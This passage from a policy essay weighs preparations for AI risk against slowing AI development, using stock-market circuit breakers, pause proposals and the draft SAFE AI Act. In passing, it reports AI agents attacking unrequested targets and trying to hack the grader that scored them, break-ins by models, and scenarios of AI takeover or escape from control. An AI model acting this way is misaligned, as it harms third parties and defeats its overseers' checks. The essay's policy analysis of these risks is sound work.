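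The trial is also small. The researchers rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and no more than two people rated each one. A rating of how well an action would work is an informed guess if no government has tried it. The researchers say they consider the ranking tentative and offer it mainly to show how the method works.

One finding suggests that cheap preparation may not be enough, though a larger study would need to confirm it. Some scenarios in which people lose control of AI required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. A government with only half of them might be unable to respond effectively. The researchers also judged that governments would have to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance.

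The method also relies on threat models. It uses nearly thirty instead of one or two, and a danger outside the four kinds would not appear in the grid. Its advice might still help with such a danger, because a government that knows whom to call in a cyberattack will be better prepared for a crisis nobody imagined. It is reasonable to hope so, but the ratings can't be used to test it.

### Halting a market without asking why

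U.S. stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall far and fast enough, whatever the cause. If the S&P 500 index of large companies falls 7% below the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 15-minute halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of a normal trading day.

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) traces these *circuit breakers* to October 19, 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in a day. The exchanges introduced the first version a year later and have adjusted it by trial and error ever since. In 1997 it halted trading after a fall of only about 4.5%, which the Dow had reached on 11 earlier days since 1945, so the exchanges raised the lowest threshold to 10%. In May 2010 the Dow dropped about 9% and recovered within minutes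 without triggering a halt. The exchanges adopted the present thresholds two years later, about a quarter of a century after the 1987 crash.

Trading halted at the 7% threshold on four days in March 2020, as investors reacted to the Covid pandemic. On March 16 the halt came one second after the market opened. The index fell further after every halt, but prices soon became less volatile, and the Working Group concluded that the halts had helped calm the market without doing harm. Its members came from the exchanges and the industry's own regulator, with advisers from large financial firms, so they were partly judging their own rule.

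#### Whether the halts make people sell

Critics suspect that circuit breakers draw prices towards the threshold, because people rush to sell before they lose the chance. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model in which this *magnet effect* occurs. They then found that contracts tracking the S&P 500 had wider price swings and more trading near a threshold, as the model predicted.

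China had an especially bad experience with circuit breakers. Vereckey recounts in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that China introduced one with a 5% threshold in January 2016. It stopped trading on two of its first four days, and the authorities soon dropped it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the discovery of what shares were worth.

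Other researchers disagree about the United States. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, studied the March 2020 halts and found that traders tended to hold back just before them. The Working Group also found no sign of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%, though it had too little evidence to judge the 20% threshold. It notes that prices kept falling after the 7% halts and never reached 13%, so neither threshold seems to have drawn prices toward it.

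Neither side's evidence is conclusive. When a market has lost 6% by lunchtime, there has usually been terrible news, which would make prices swing even without a circuit breaker. And even if prices fall further after a halt, some traders may still have hurried to sell before it. The Chinese case does suggest that a circuit breaker can make matters worse if an ordinary bad day is enough to trigger it. Hui Chen, who co-wrote the critical study, recommends wider thresholds in markets where prices normally move a lot, and wants regulators to look for direct signs that trading has broken down.

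#### What a circuit breaker for AI would need

Circuit breakers are the clearest evidence that a rule can respond to size and speed without anyone first identifying the cause. But the exchanges built a good deal of knowledge into the rule. It applies only to falls, so a rise of 20% in a day wouldn't trigger it. The exchanges could choose that direction because they had learned from 1987 to fear a panic in which sellers can't find buyers. A similar rule for AI might respond to a sudden jump in what models can do, but such a jump could be good news, like a rise in the market.

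The exchanges also have a number that everyone accepts and a computer can check every second. AI has no equivalent, for the same reasons that it is hard to find a counterpart to carbon dioxide. A false alarm also does little harm when trading stops for only 15 minutes. If an AI threshold triggered a delay of months, false alarms would do much more harm. There would be a magnet effect too, because companies would have a strong reason to train or release their next model before they reached the threshold.

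### How much of a threat model AI rules need

Existing AI rules and safeguards also differ in how much people have to know about a danger before anything happens.

The European Union's AI Act has the rule closest to a circuit breaker. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a *systemic risk* if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, even if nobody has said what the model might do wrong. Ten thousand chips, each doing 400 trillion calculations a second, would pass that threshold in about 29 days. The developer can try to show that the model doesn't belong in this category, and the European Commission can add models that used less computing power.

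A developer whose training run is large enough has to evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The evaluation requires threat models, because testers need to know what to look for. The code of practice that companies can follow to meet these duties names four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Using size to decide which developers have these duties, and threat models to decide what they test for, seems sensible, because a large training run is weak evidence of danger but the duties it triggers are mild compared with a ban.

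*If-then commitments* need a threat model from the start. A developer promises to take particular measures if a model gains a particular dangerous ability. For example, it might promise not to release a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon until the model has strong protection against misuse. The developer doesn't have to predict when this will happen, which helps when experts disagree about timing by decades. But a danger that nobody wrote down triggers no measures. Mengesha and colleagues add that the thresholds differ a lot between companies, and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

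A general ability to stop AI systems requires the least advance knowledge of what might go wrong. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The same system works whether the model is attacking a stranger's website or doing something no one has thought of.

But the 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order. Anthropic's first search of its own records missed one of the four break-ins by its models, and a switch is no use during an attack nobody has noticed. Stopping a model also can't undo what it has already done or reach copies on other people's computers. If hospitals came to depend on the model, stopping it could itself cause harm.

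| Measure | What sets it off | Threat model needed to set it off | Threat model needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market circuit breaker | A large fall within a day | None on the day, but the designers had one | None |
| EU computing threshold | A large training run | None | Yes, to decide what to test |
| If-then commitment | A named dangerous ability | Yes | Yes, to choose the safeguard |
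| System for halting AI | An order to stop | Only a sign that something is wrong | Yes, to decide when to restart |

People can set the computing threshold and build the system for halting AI before they have a threat model, but they will soon need one. Someone who has halted an AI system without knowing what went wrong will have trouble deciding when to switch it back on. Stock exchanges avoid this problem by resuming trading 15 minutes after a halt, whatever the cause, which is safe only because a falling market can't do much irreparable damage in an afternoon.

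### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, think policy should centre on preparations of this kind. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call the approach *resilience*, a term they take from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens. It means acting before a harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. They prefer resilience to precaution because they think the risks of AI are too hard to establish before people use it.

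Their proposals fall into four groups:

- protecting institutions that help a society cope with any shock, such as a free press;
- building knowledge and skill, for instance by hiring more technical experts into government;
- measures against AI risks that help whatever the future of AI, such as early-warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers;
- spreading AI more widely, through open models and more competition, so that defenders have it too and nobody has too much power.

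They hope that people with very different fears about AI can support the first three. That seems realistic, since an early-warning system would be useful to both Kokotajlo and Narayanan. These preparations would also avoid a problem they see with restrictions. They think a liberal government shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people reject, and hiring engineers into a ministry doesn't limit anyone's freedom.

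Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the fourth group might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but they cautiously recommend it, provided that governments become readier to change course. They think the alternative, restricting powerful AI to a few companies, would make society more brittle, because many services would then depend on the same models and share their flaws. This is a good point about coupling, but a government that changes its mind can't recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded, so being ready to change course offers less protection here than it does in managing Dutch beaches.

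#### Learning what the risk is

Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in itself. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The figure reflected what they didn't yet know about its path, and further observations settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor believe the danger of catastrophically misaligned AI is similar, in that research might show there is no such risk. They contrast this with a forecast of nuclear war, which depends mostly on events that haven't happened yet.

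They therefore recommend research on how criminals actually use AI, rules that require companies to disclose failures, and joint projects between researchers who disagree. They would also judge every AI policy partly by how much people will learn from it. This partly answers the complaint that nobody can plan research into an unnamed danger, because a government that collects reports of everything that goes wrong with AI may find a kind of failure nobody had predicted.

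But governments would have to keep paying for new research on AI because companies keep replacing their models, whereas an asteroid stays on the same path while astronomers measure it.

#### Harms that allow no recovery

The main objection to resilience is that it helps only if there are survivors. A town with savings, spare pumps and neighbours who can help can rebuild after a flood, but no stock of supplies would help humanity recover from extinction. For this reason, Taleb and his colleagues treat ruin separately from harm that can be recovered from.

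Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this, because their version of resilience also includes keeping a shock from turning into harm. Suppose somebody publishes an AI model that can help design a virus. If laboratories refuse to sell dangerous materials to strangers, the shock may never become an epidemic. But those laboratories know what to refuse because somebody has named the threat. There is a similar hint in the trial by Mengesha and colleagues. The only capabilities that existential scenarios required beyond those for lesser global catastrophes were abilities to contain AI by cutting off its models, computing power, infrastructure or use. These have to work before the damage is complete.

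How much this objection matters depends on how likely a permanent catastrophe is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country faces a 10% chance of an AI crisis that would do 100 points of damage and a 0.1% chance of a permanent catastrophe that would do 100,000. The expected losses are 10 and 100. Preparations that cost 1 point and halve the damage from the crisis save 5 points on average, so they are clearly worthwhile, but they remove less than a twentieth of the total expected loss. If the chance of the permanent catastrophe is instead one in a million, its expected loss is only 0.1, and the same preparations remove about half of the total.

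People who disagree about extinction can therefore agree to fund general preparations, even if they disagree about whether these are nearly enough. Such preparations make premise 5 true for cheap precautions against harms that people can survive. They offer little against permanent harms unless people can stop the process in time, and those who have to order the stop may have no smaller disaster beforehand to learn from.

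## What slowing AI down would cost and what could justify it

Slowing AI down would give people more time to prevent a permanent catastrophe, but it would also delay any good AI does. The harm from that delay makes slowing down the hard case for premise 5, which claims that some precaution reduces unnamed harms without doing equal harm itself.

Suppose a precaution costs C, and the loss it might prevent would cost L. On average, the precaution is worth its cost only if it cuts the chance of the loss by at least

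C / L

If a slowdown does 1 unit of harm and a catastrophe would do 1,000, the slowdown has to cut the chance of catastrophe by at least a tenth of a percentage point to be justified.

The scale of disruption helps estimate L, the size of the possible loss, but not how much a slowdown would reduce the chance of that loss. A homeowner with a $400,000 house could spend $20 on a smoke alarm or a lucky horseshoe, and either would be worth buying if it cut the chance of losing the house by 1 in 20,000. The homeowner should buy the alarm because people know how alarms reduce that chance.

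Anyone who recommends slowing AI down has to explain how it would help, because there is no record of earlier AI slowdowns. People can sometimes estimate a benefit from past results without knowing the mechanism. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, because they could see that it did.

A structural account can partly explain why slowing AI down would reduce risk. Suppose regulators need six months to find the serious faults in a new model, and companies replace their models every four months. If companies took eight months instead, regulators could finish before each model was replaced, whatever the faults were. That gives us reason to expect fewer uncorrected faults. But estimating the chance of a catastrophe also requires estimating how often an uncorrected fault would cause one, which is hard to do without a threat model.

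### What people gain by waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used the development of wild land to explain why it can be worth waiting before making an irreversible choice. A government that leaves an old forest standing this year can still clear it next year, but it can't get the forest back after clearing it. If officials might learn more about the forest's value in the meantime, leaving it alone has extra value because it keeps both choices open.

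The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that going ahead has a 95% chance of gaining 100 points and a 5% chance of losing 1,000. The average result is 95 − 50 = 45, so going ahead beats giving up. Now suppose that people could wait at a cost of 5, and that if the bad case is the true one, they have a chance q of finding out in time to call the project off. The average result of waiting is

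95 − 50(1 − q) − 5 = 40 + 50q

which is more than 45 if q is above 10%.

| Chance of discovering the bad case in time | Average result of waiting | Compared with going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 5 worse |
| 10% | 45 | Equal |
| 50% | 65 | 20 better |
| 100% | 90 | 45 better |

If people could repair the fault instead of calling the project off, they would turn the loss of 1,000 into a gain of 100, and the threshold for q would fall slightly, to about 9%. False alarms matter more, because if the investigation also led people to abandon one good project in ten, q would have to exceed 29%.

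So a delay in this example is justified by what people learn or repair during it. An extra year of safety is valuable even if nobody learns anything, but if nothing changes during that year, the same reason for delay will apply the next year and every year after that. It therefore supports never building the technology, a view someone could hold, rather than waiting to build it.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the chance of an AI disaster depends on how carefully people build AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. If the odds were fixed, a slowdown would only postpone the risk.

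### Who wants to slow AI, and why

By the summer of 2026, the wish to slow AI down had spread inside the industry. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. But people who want to slow down can have very different reasons, and only some of those reasons come from the size and speed of the change.

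In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first, which is close to the argument from scale, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was a threat model based on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the good of the group and tried to hack into the grader that scored their work. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

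Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes people can build it safely. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China. If China proved determined to race, he would then have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. His case depends on a specific danger, that companies will build superintelligent AI before anyone knows how to align it, and on a forecast that solving alignment will take many years.

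Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, favors a different pause. Speaking as a private citizen, he says companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down, and the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. He also gives a reason that depends only on speed. He sees "very little chance" that so fast a transition will look smooth (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

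Few people would disagree with that last remark, but a rough transition could mean anything from a bad recession to the end of humanity. Someone in Erdil's position would want to know which of these it meant before accepting a pause. Christiano's answer comes from his account of takeover and theft.

#### The car in the fog

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that the driver can hardly see a hand. The analogy seems to need no threat model. Häggström first took Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h and revised this to 85 after reading the second essay, but thinks the driver has to stop in either case.

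The driver in this story knows there is a canyon but not where its edge is. If the driver didn't know about the canyon, the fog would be a reason to slow down for ordinary obstacles, but probably not to abandon the journey. The canyon stands for superintelligence that people can't control, so Häggström's argument also relies on a specific danger.

Very roughly, a car on a dry road needs 45 metres to brake from 90 km/h and 14 metres from 50 km/h. Slowing to 50 would be enough if the driver could see 20 metres ahead, but not in Häggström's fog. Similarly, whether people should slow AI or stop it depends on how early they would notice a disaster coming, compared with how long they would need to halt. A company can stop its own model in seconds, but an agreement between governments could take years.

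| Who | What should slow | What the case rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The use of new models to improve their successors | Speed, and misaligned swarms of agents |
| Lifland | AI research and development | Superintelligence that nobody knows how to align |
| Christiano | Better algorithms, until companies can prevent theft | Takeover and theft, with speed as a further reason |
| Häggström | The race to superintelligence, which should stop | An unseen edge, but a known canyon |

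### Pause to do what?

The value of waiting depends on the answer to a question from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: "pause to do what?" Amodei used to think there was no good answer. When people proposed a pause in 2023, AI models could hardly act in the world or deceive anyone, and he compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He considers today's models extremely useful for research on what goes wrong. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to advance alignment.

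In the earlier example's terms, Amodei thinks that q was close to zero in 2023 and is now well above the threshold. His claim about 2023 is fairly convincing, since nobody could have studied swarms of agents before they existed. His claim about the present is a judgement about how fast alignment research will go. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI. If Lifland is right, a one-year slowdown might use up much of America's lead and leave the main problem unsolved.

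Amodei's comparison with bacteria also raises a question about timing. If researchers learn more from today's models than they did from those of 2023, they may learn even more from next year's, so it could be better to save a limited amount of delay for later. Christiano gives a reason to use some of it now. If companies can't prevent theft, a company that sees its model going wrong in the middle of an intelligence explosion will have a lot to lose by slowing down, because someone else could take the model and carry on. A pause used to improve security would make a later pause possible. This argument is very similar to the case for leaving the forest standing, and it doesn't require anyone to solve alignment first. It does depend on a particular threat, because nobody would use a pause to prevent theft unless they expected someone to try it.

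Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, reports that Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wants an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Companies could keep selling access to existing models, and would use the time to make them more reliable, close the loopholes that let users get around safeguards, and help repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. These are all known problems, so Hendrycks's programme doesn't rest on scale alone either. They also don't explain why the pause should be indefinite, since people could finish some of this work.

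A supporter of the argument from scale would answer Patel's question differently, by saying that society should use the time to adapt. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, is sceptical of this answer in Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*. Governments reacted to Covid within weeks but have been slow to act on climate change. Barak fears that AI may be more like climate change, with dangers that are diffuse, politically contested, and gradual at first but then sudden. In that case, society might not adapt much during a pause. He is more persuaded by the argument that a pause could let safety and alignment research catch up.

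Models of rate-induced tipping give a reason to prefer slower change only because the system in them keeps adjusting as conditions change. This is a serious problem for the argument from scale, since a parliament that ignores AI throughout gains nothing from having seven years instead of five. Supporters of a slowdown would have a better case if they named the adjustments they wanted and secured funding for them. For example, a government could use a two-year slowdown to train inspectors and find second suppliers for hospitals, though it could also start on both without one.

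### How much time the proposals would buy

Amodei's most specific proposal is a waiting period. A company that develops a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen the period. The wait is meant to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version.

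Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated that a 60-to-90-day waiting period, starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. All these figures are medians from wide ranges.

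Häggström, whom the 14-day offer leaves almost speechless, assumes that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, but AI Futures estimates a much shorter delay, probably in part because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait for permission to use the new one. The project also estimated that postponing a large training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continued, though it thinks this figure is slightly too low. A rule can therefore block a step that looks important without slowing AI development much.

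A two-week wait can still be reasonable. It does little harm, so by the break-even rule it has to achieve very little, and Lifland sees some value in practising the technique. But two extra weeks is far less than the year or two that Amodei wants for alignment research.

#### The SAFE AI Act

A proposed American law would let officials directly limit the pace of AI development. Two House Democrats and a House Republican announced the outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and had a discussion draft by early December (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026; Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body in the Commerce Department, require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate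 of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing their models. The Center could also require a certain level of human oversight, a power that they say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

This power is close to what the argument from scale would support. It applies to the speed of the change, and a limit on growth would slow a model's dangerous abilities whether or not anyone had identified them. But officials would still have to choose a number for the limit, and the speed of AI progress alone doesn't show whether capabilities should take twice as long to grow or ten times as long. American courts can also overturn a regulation if the agency hasn't given a reasoned explanation for it, so officials would probably have to explain which dangers their limit reduced and why a looser one wouldn't do.

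Officials would also have trouble measuring capabilities, which may be why the draft covers inputs such as computing power as well.

The timetable might matter more than either problem. The Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most of the measures would take 18 months to start. Christiano thinks there is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives within a year, and if it does, the limits on growth will come too late. If Erdil is right that full automation is more likely around 2040, 18 months is a reasonable time to write careful rules.

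### What a slowdown would cost

#### Later cures

Amodei feels the harm of delay personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

The break-even rule can put a rough size on this cost. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, and about 60 million die each year from all causes. Suppose that AI would otherwise have cured cancer overnight, or, more extravagantly, ended death altogether. If we count each life lost to disease the same as a life lost in an extinction that kills all 8.3 billion people now alive, a delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of extinction by at least this much:

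| Length of delay | If AI would have cured cancer | If AI would have ended all death |
|---|---|---|
| Two months | 0.02 percentage points | 0.12 percentage points |
| One year | 0.12 percentage points | 0.7 percentage points |
| Ten years | 1.2 percentage points | 7 percentage points |

These thresholds are probably too high, because no cure reaches everybody overnight and the calculation leaves out people who would be born later. Even so, most are low for anyone who takes extinction seriously. If someone thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, a year's delay is justified, even in the extreme case, if it removes about a fourteenth of that risk. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million can't justify even the two-month delay, because removing the whole risk wouldn't be enough. A better estimate of how many people AI could cure would do little to settle their disagreement, which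 is about how dangerous AI is.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues that the stakes of regulating AI too much are small compared with those of regulating it too little. This is a good reply to people who treat any delay as a disaster. Besides scale, her comparison requires a chance of catastrophe large enough to matter and a reason to think regulation would reduce that chance.

Exemptions could further reduce the benefits lost to a pause. Hendrycks would let work on narrow models continue, including Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He also says that leading companies other than Google have few people working on healthcare, with one or none at some, because their revenue comes from coding. If so, a pause would delay fewer cures than one might expect from the companies' hopes for medicine. But a general model can help a biologist even if its developer has no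 healthcare team, so a pause would still delay some medical progress.

These calculations also assume that a slowdown does no harm beyond delaying benefits. If a slowdown could itself lead to a catastrophe, the stakes of over-regulation would no longer be small, and we would have to weigh one possible disaster against another, as with minimax regret.

#### Rivals who keep going

One way a slowdown could raise the danger is by letting a less careful developer get ahead. Suppose that a careful developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a careless rival has a 20% chance, and the rival has a 10% chance of finishing first. The overall risk is

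0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 11%

Now suppose a slowdown cuts the careful developer's risk to 6% but lets the rival catch up. The overall risk falls to 10.2% if the rival's chance of finishing first rises to 30%, but grows to 13% if that chance rises to 50%. The slowdown breaks even when the rival's chance is about 36%.

Amodei and Lifland both worry about China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the US lead, so a slowdown needs China's cooperation. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China, but Lifland reads his second essay as implying that a US slowdown could probably make the risk very small.

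Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out that an American slowdown would also slow China to some extent. Chinese companies would have less capable American models to *distil*, which means training their own models on another model's output, and there would be less worth stealing. Christiano's concern about theft similarly implies that racing ahead wouldn't give an American company a secure lead if China could steal the best model, because the company would be doing the research for both sides. This weakens the objection about rivals, but only for rivals that depend on American work. Supporters of a slowdown could investigate how much Chinese progress would continue without that work.

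#### The power to enforce it

Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, told the same DealBook panel as Hendrycks that enforcing a ban on AI training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". This seems exaggerated at present, because inspectors could start with the large data centres where companies train leading models, without inspecting everyone else's laptops.

But Hendrycks wants an indefinite pause, and Hodak's objection gets stronger the longer a pause lasts. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, and better methods halve that number every year. After ten years it would take about 100 chips, and inspectors would have to watch thousands of ordinary companies and universities. A government could prevent this by stopping research into better methods, as Christiano wants companies to do for a limited time. To enforce that for decades, it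 would have to watch what researchers think about and publish, which is much closer to what Hodak fears.

Barak also worries about enforcement. Inspectors may struggle to tell alignment research from work that makes models more capable, and a company could disguise training a model as simply running one. Very intrusive checks could concentrate power in whoever carries them out. A pause might also protect the leading companies, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured countries that had tested a bomb before it. Barak notes that the world accepted this drawback for nuclear weapons, but he thinks AI is different because it has so many peaceful uses.

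He nevertheless thinks a verified pause is worth keeping as an option. He was also pleasantly surprised that the AI Futures Project's plan for one includes complete openness about research and wide access to AI, which would spread power as well as concentrate it. Keeping options open matters here too, because an inspection agency whose mandate expires after three years is easier to correct than a permanent one if fears about it prove right.

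#### The rush afterwards

Change can also build up during a pause. Barak expects that if companies had to stop releasing new models but could keep selling old ones, they might compete even harder for customers before the pause ended. Governments might likewise do as much research as possible while staying just below the agreed threshold.

Chips could pile up in the same way. If the computing power available for a single training run doubled every year during a three-year pause, the first run afterwards could be eight times as large as the last one before it. People would then face all at once a change that would otherwise have been spread over three years. This would be an especially bad result for anyone who wanted a pause because society can't keep up with fast change.

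Rules could reduce the rush after a pause by lifting the pause in stages or by also limiting chips. A steady speed limit, such as the SAFE AI Act would allow, avoids most of the rush because development doesn't restart all at once. Here the argument from scale can help to choose between policies, since it gives a reason to prefer slower growth to a stop followed by a rush, even if nobody specifies the harm.

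### Narrow rules and the "hot mess"

Barak prefers restrictions "narrowly tailored to address specific measurable risks". One such restriction might require laboratories to screen orders for synthetic DNA. People can check whether the screening works, and it doesn't delay an AI model that helps doctors read scans.

Such rules are no use against a danger that nobody can measure, and Barak guesses that if AI turns out badly, it will be through a danger of that kind. In this scenario, which he calls the "hot mess", many economic, social and political changes arrive within a short time and combine unpredictably. It is the catch-all category in his list of bad futures, alongside misuse, loss of control and the seizure of power. He compares it to the First World War, which no government had intended to last four years and spread across the world.

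Barak's view is very close to premises 1 to 3, but he doesn't want a broad slowdown. He would prepare for the hot mess by improving technical safety, sharing AI's economic benefits widely, updating laws against surveillance and making society more resilient. He would also keep releasing advanced models to the public, with strong monitoring, because outsiders are less likely to notice failures when companies and armies use the models in secret.

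He is cautious about restrictions because they could add to the disorder. In his scenario, people blame AI for heavy job losses, and then terrorists use it in an attack. The American government panics and withdraws all new models from general use. Only AI companies and the security services still have them, and rumours spread about what they can do. China begins a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a brief advantage and strikes first.

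Someone who favours a slowdown could tell an equally plausible story in which the government does nothing and a botnet takes down the internet. Neither story is much use as a forecast. But a critic of AI could accept one point from Barak's story: a government that had agreed on limits with other countries beforehand, and tightened them in steps, would be less likely to frighten a rival than one that took every new model for itself in the week after an attack.
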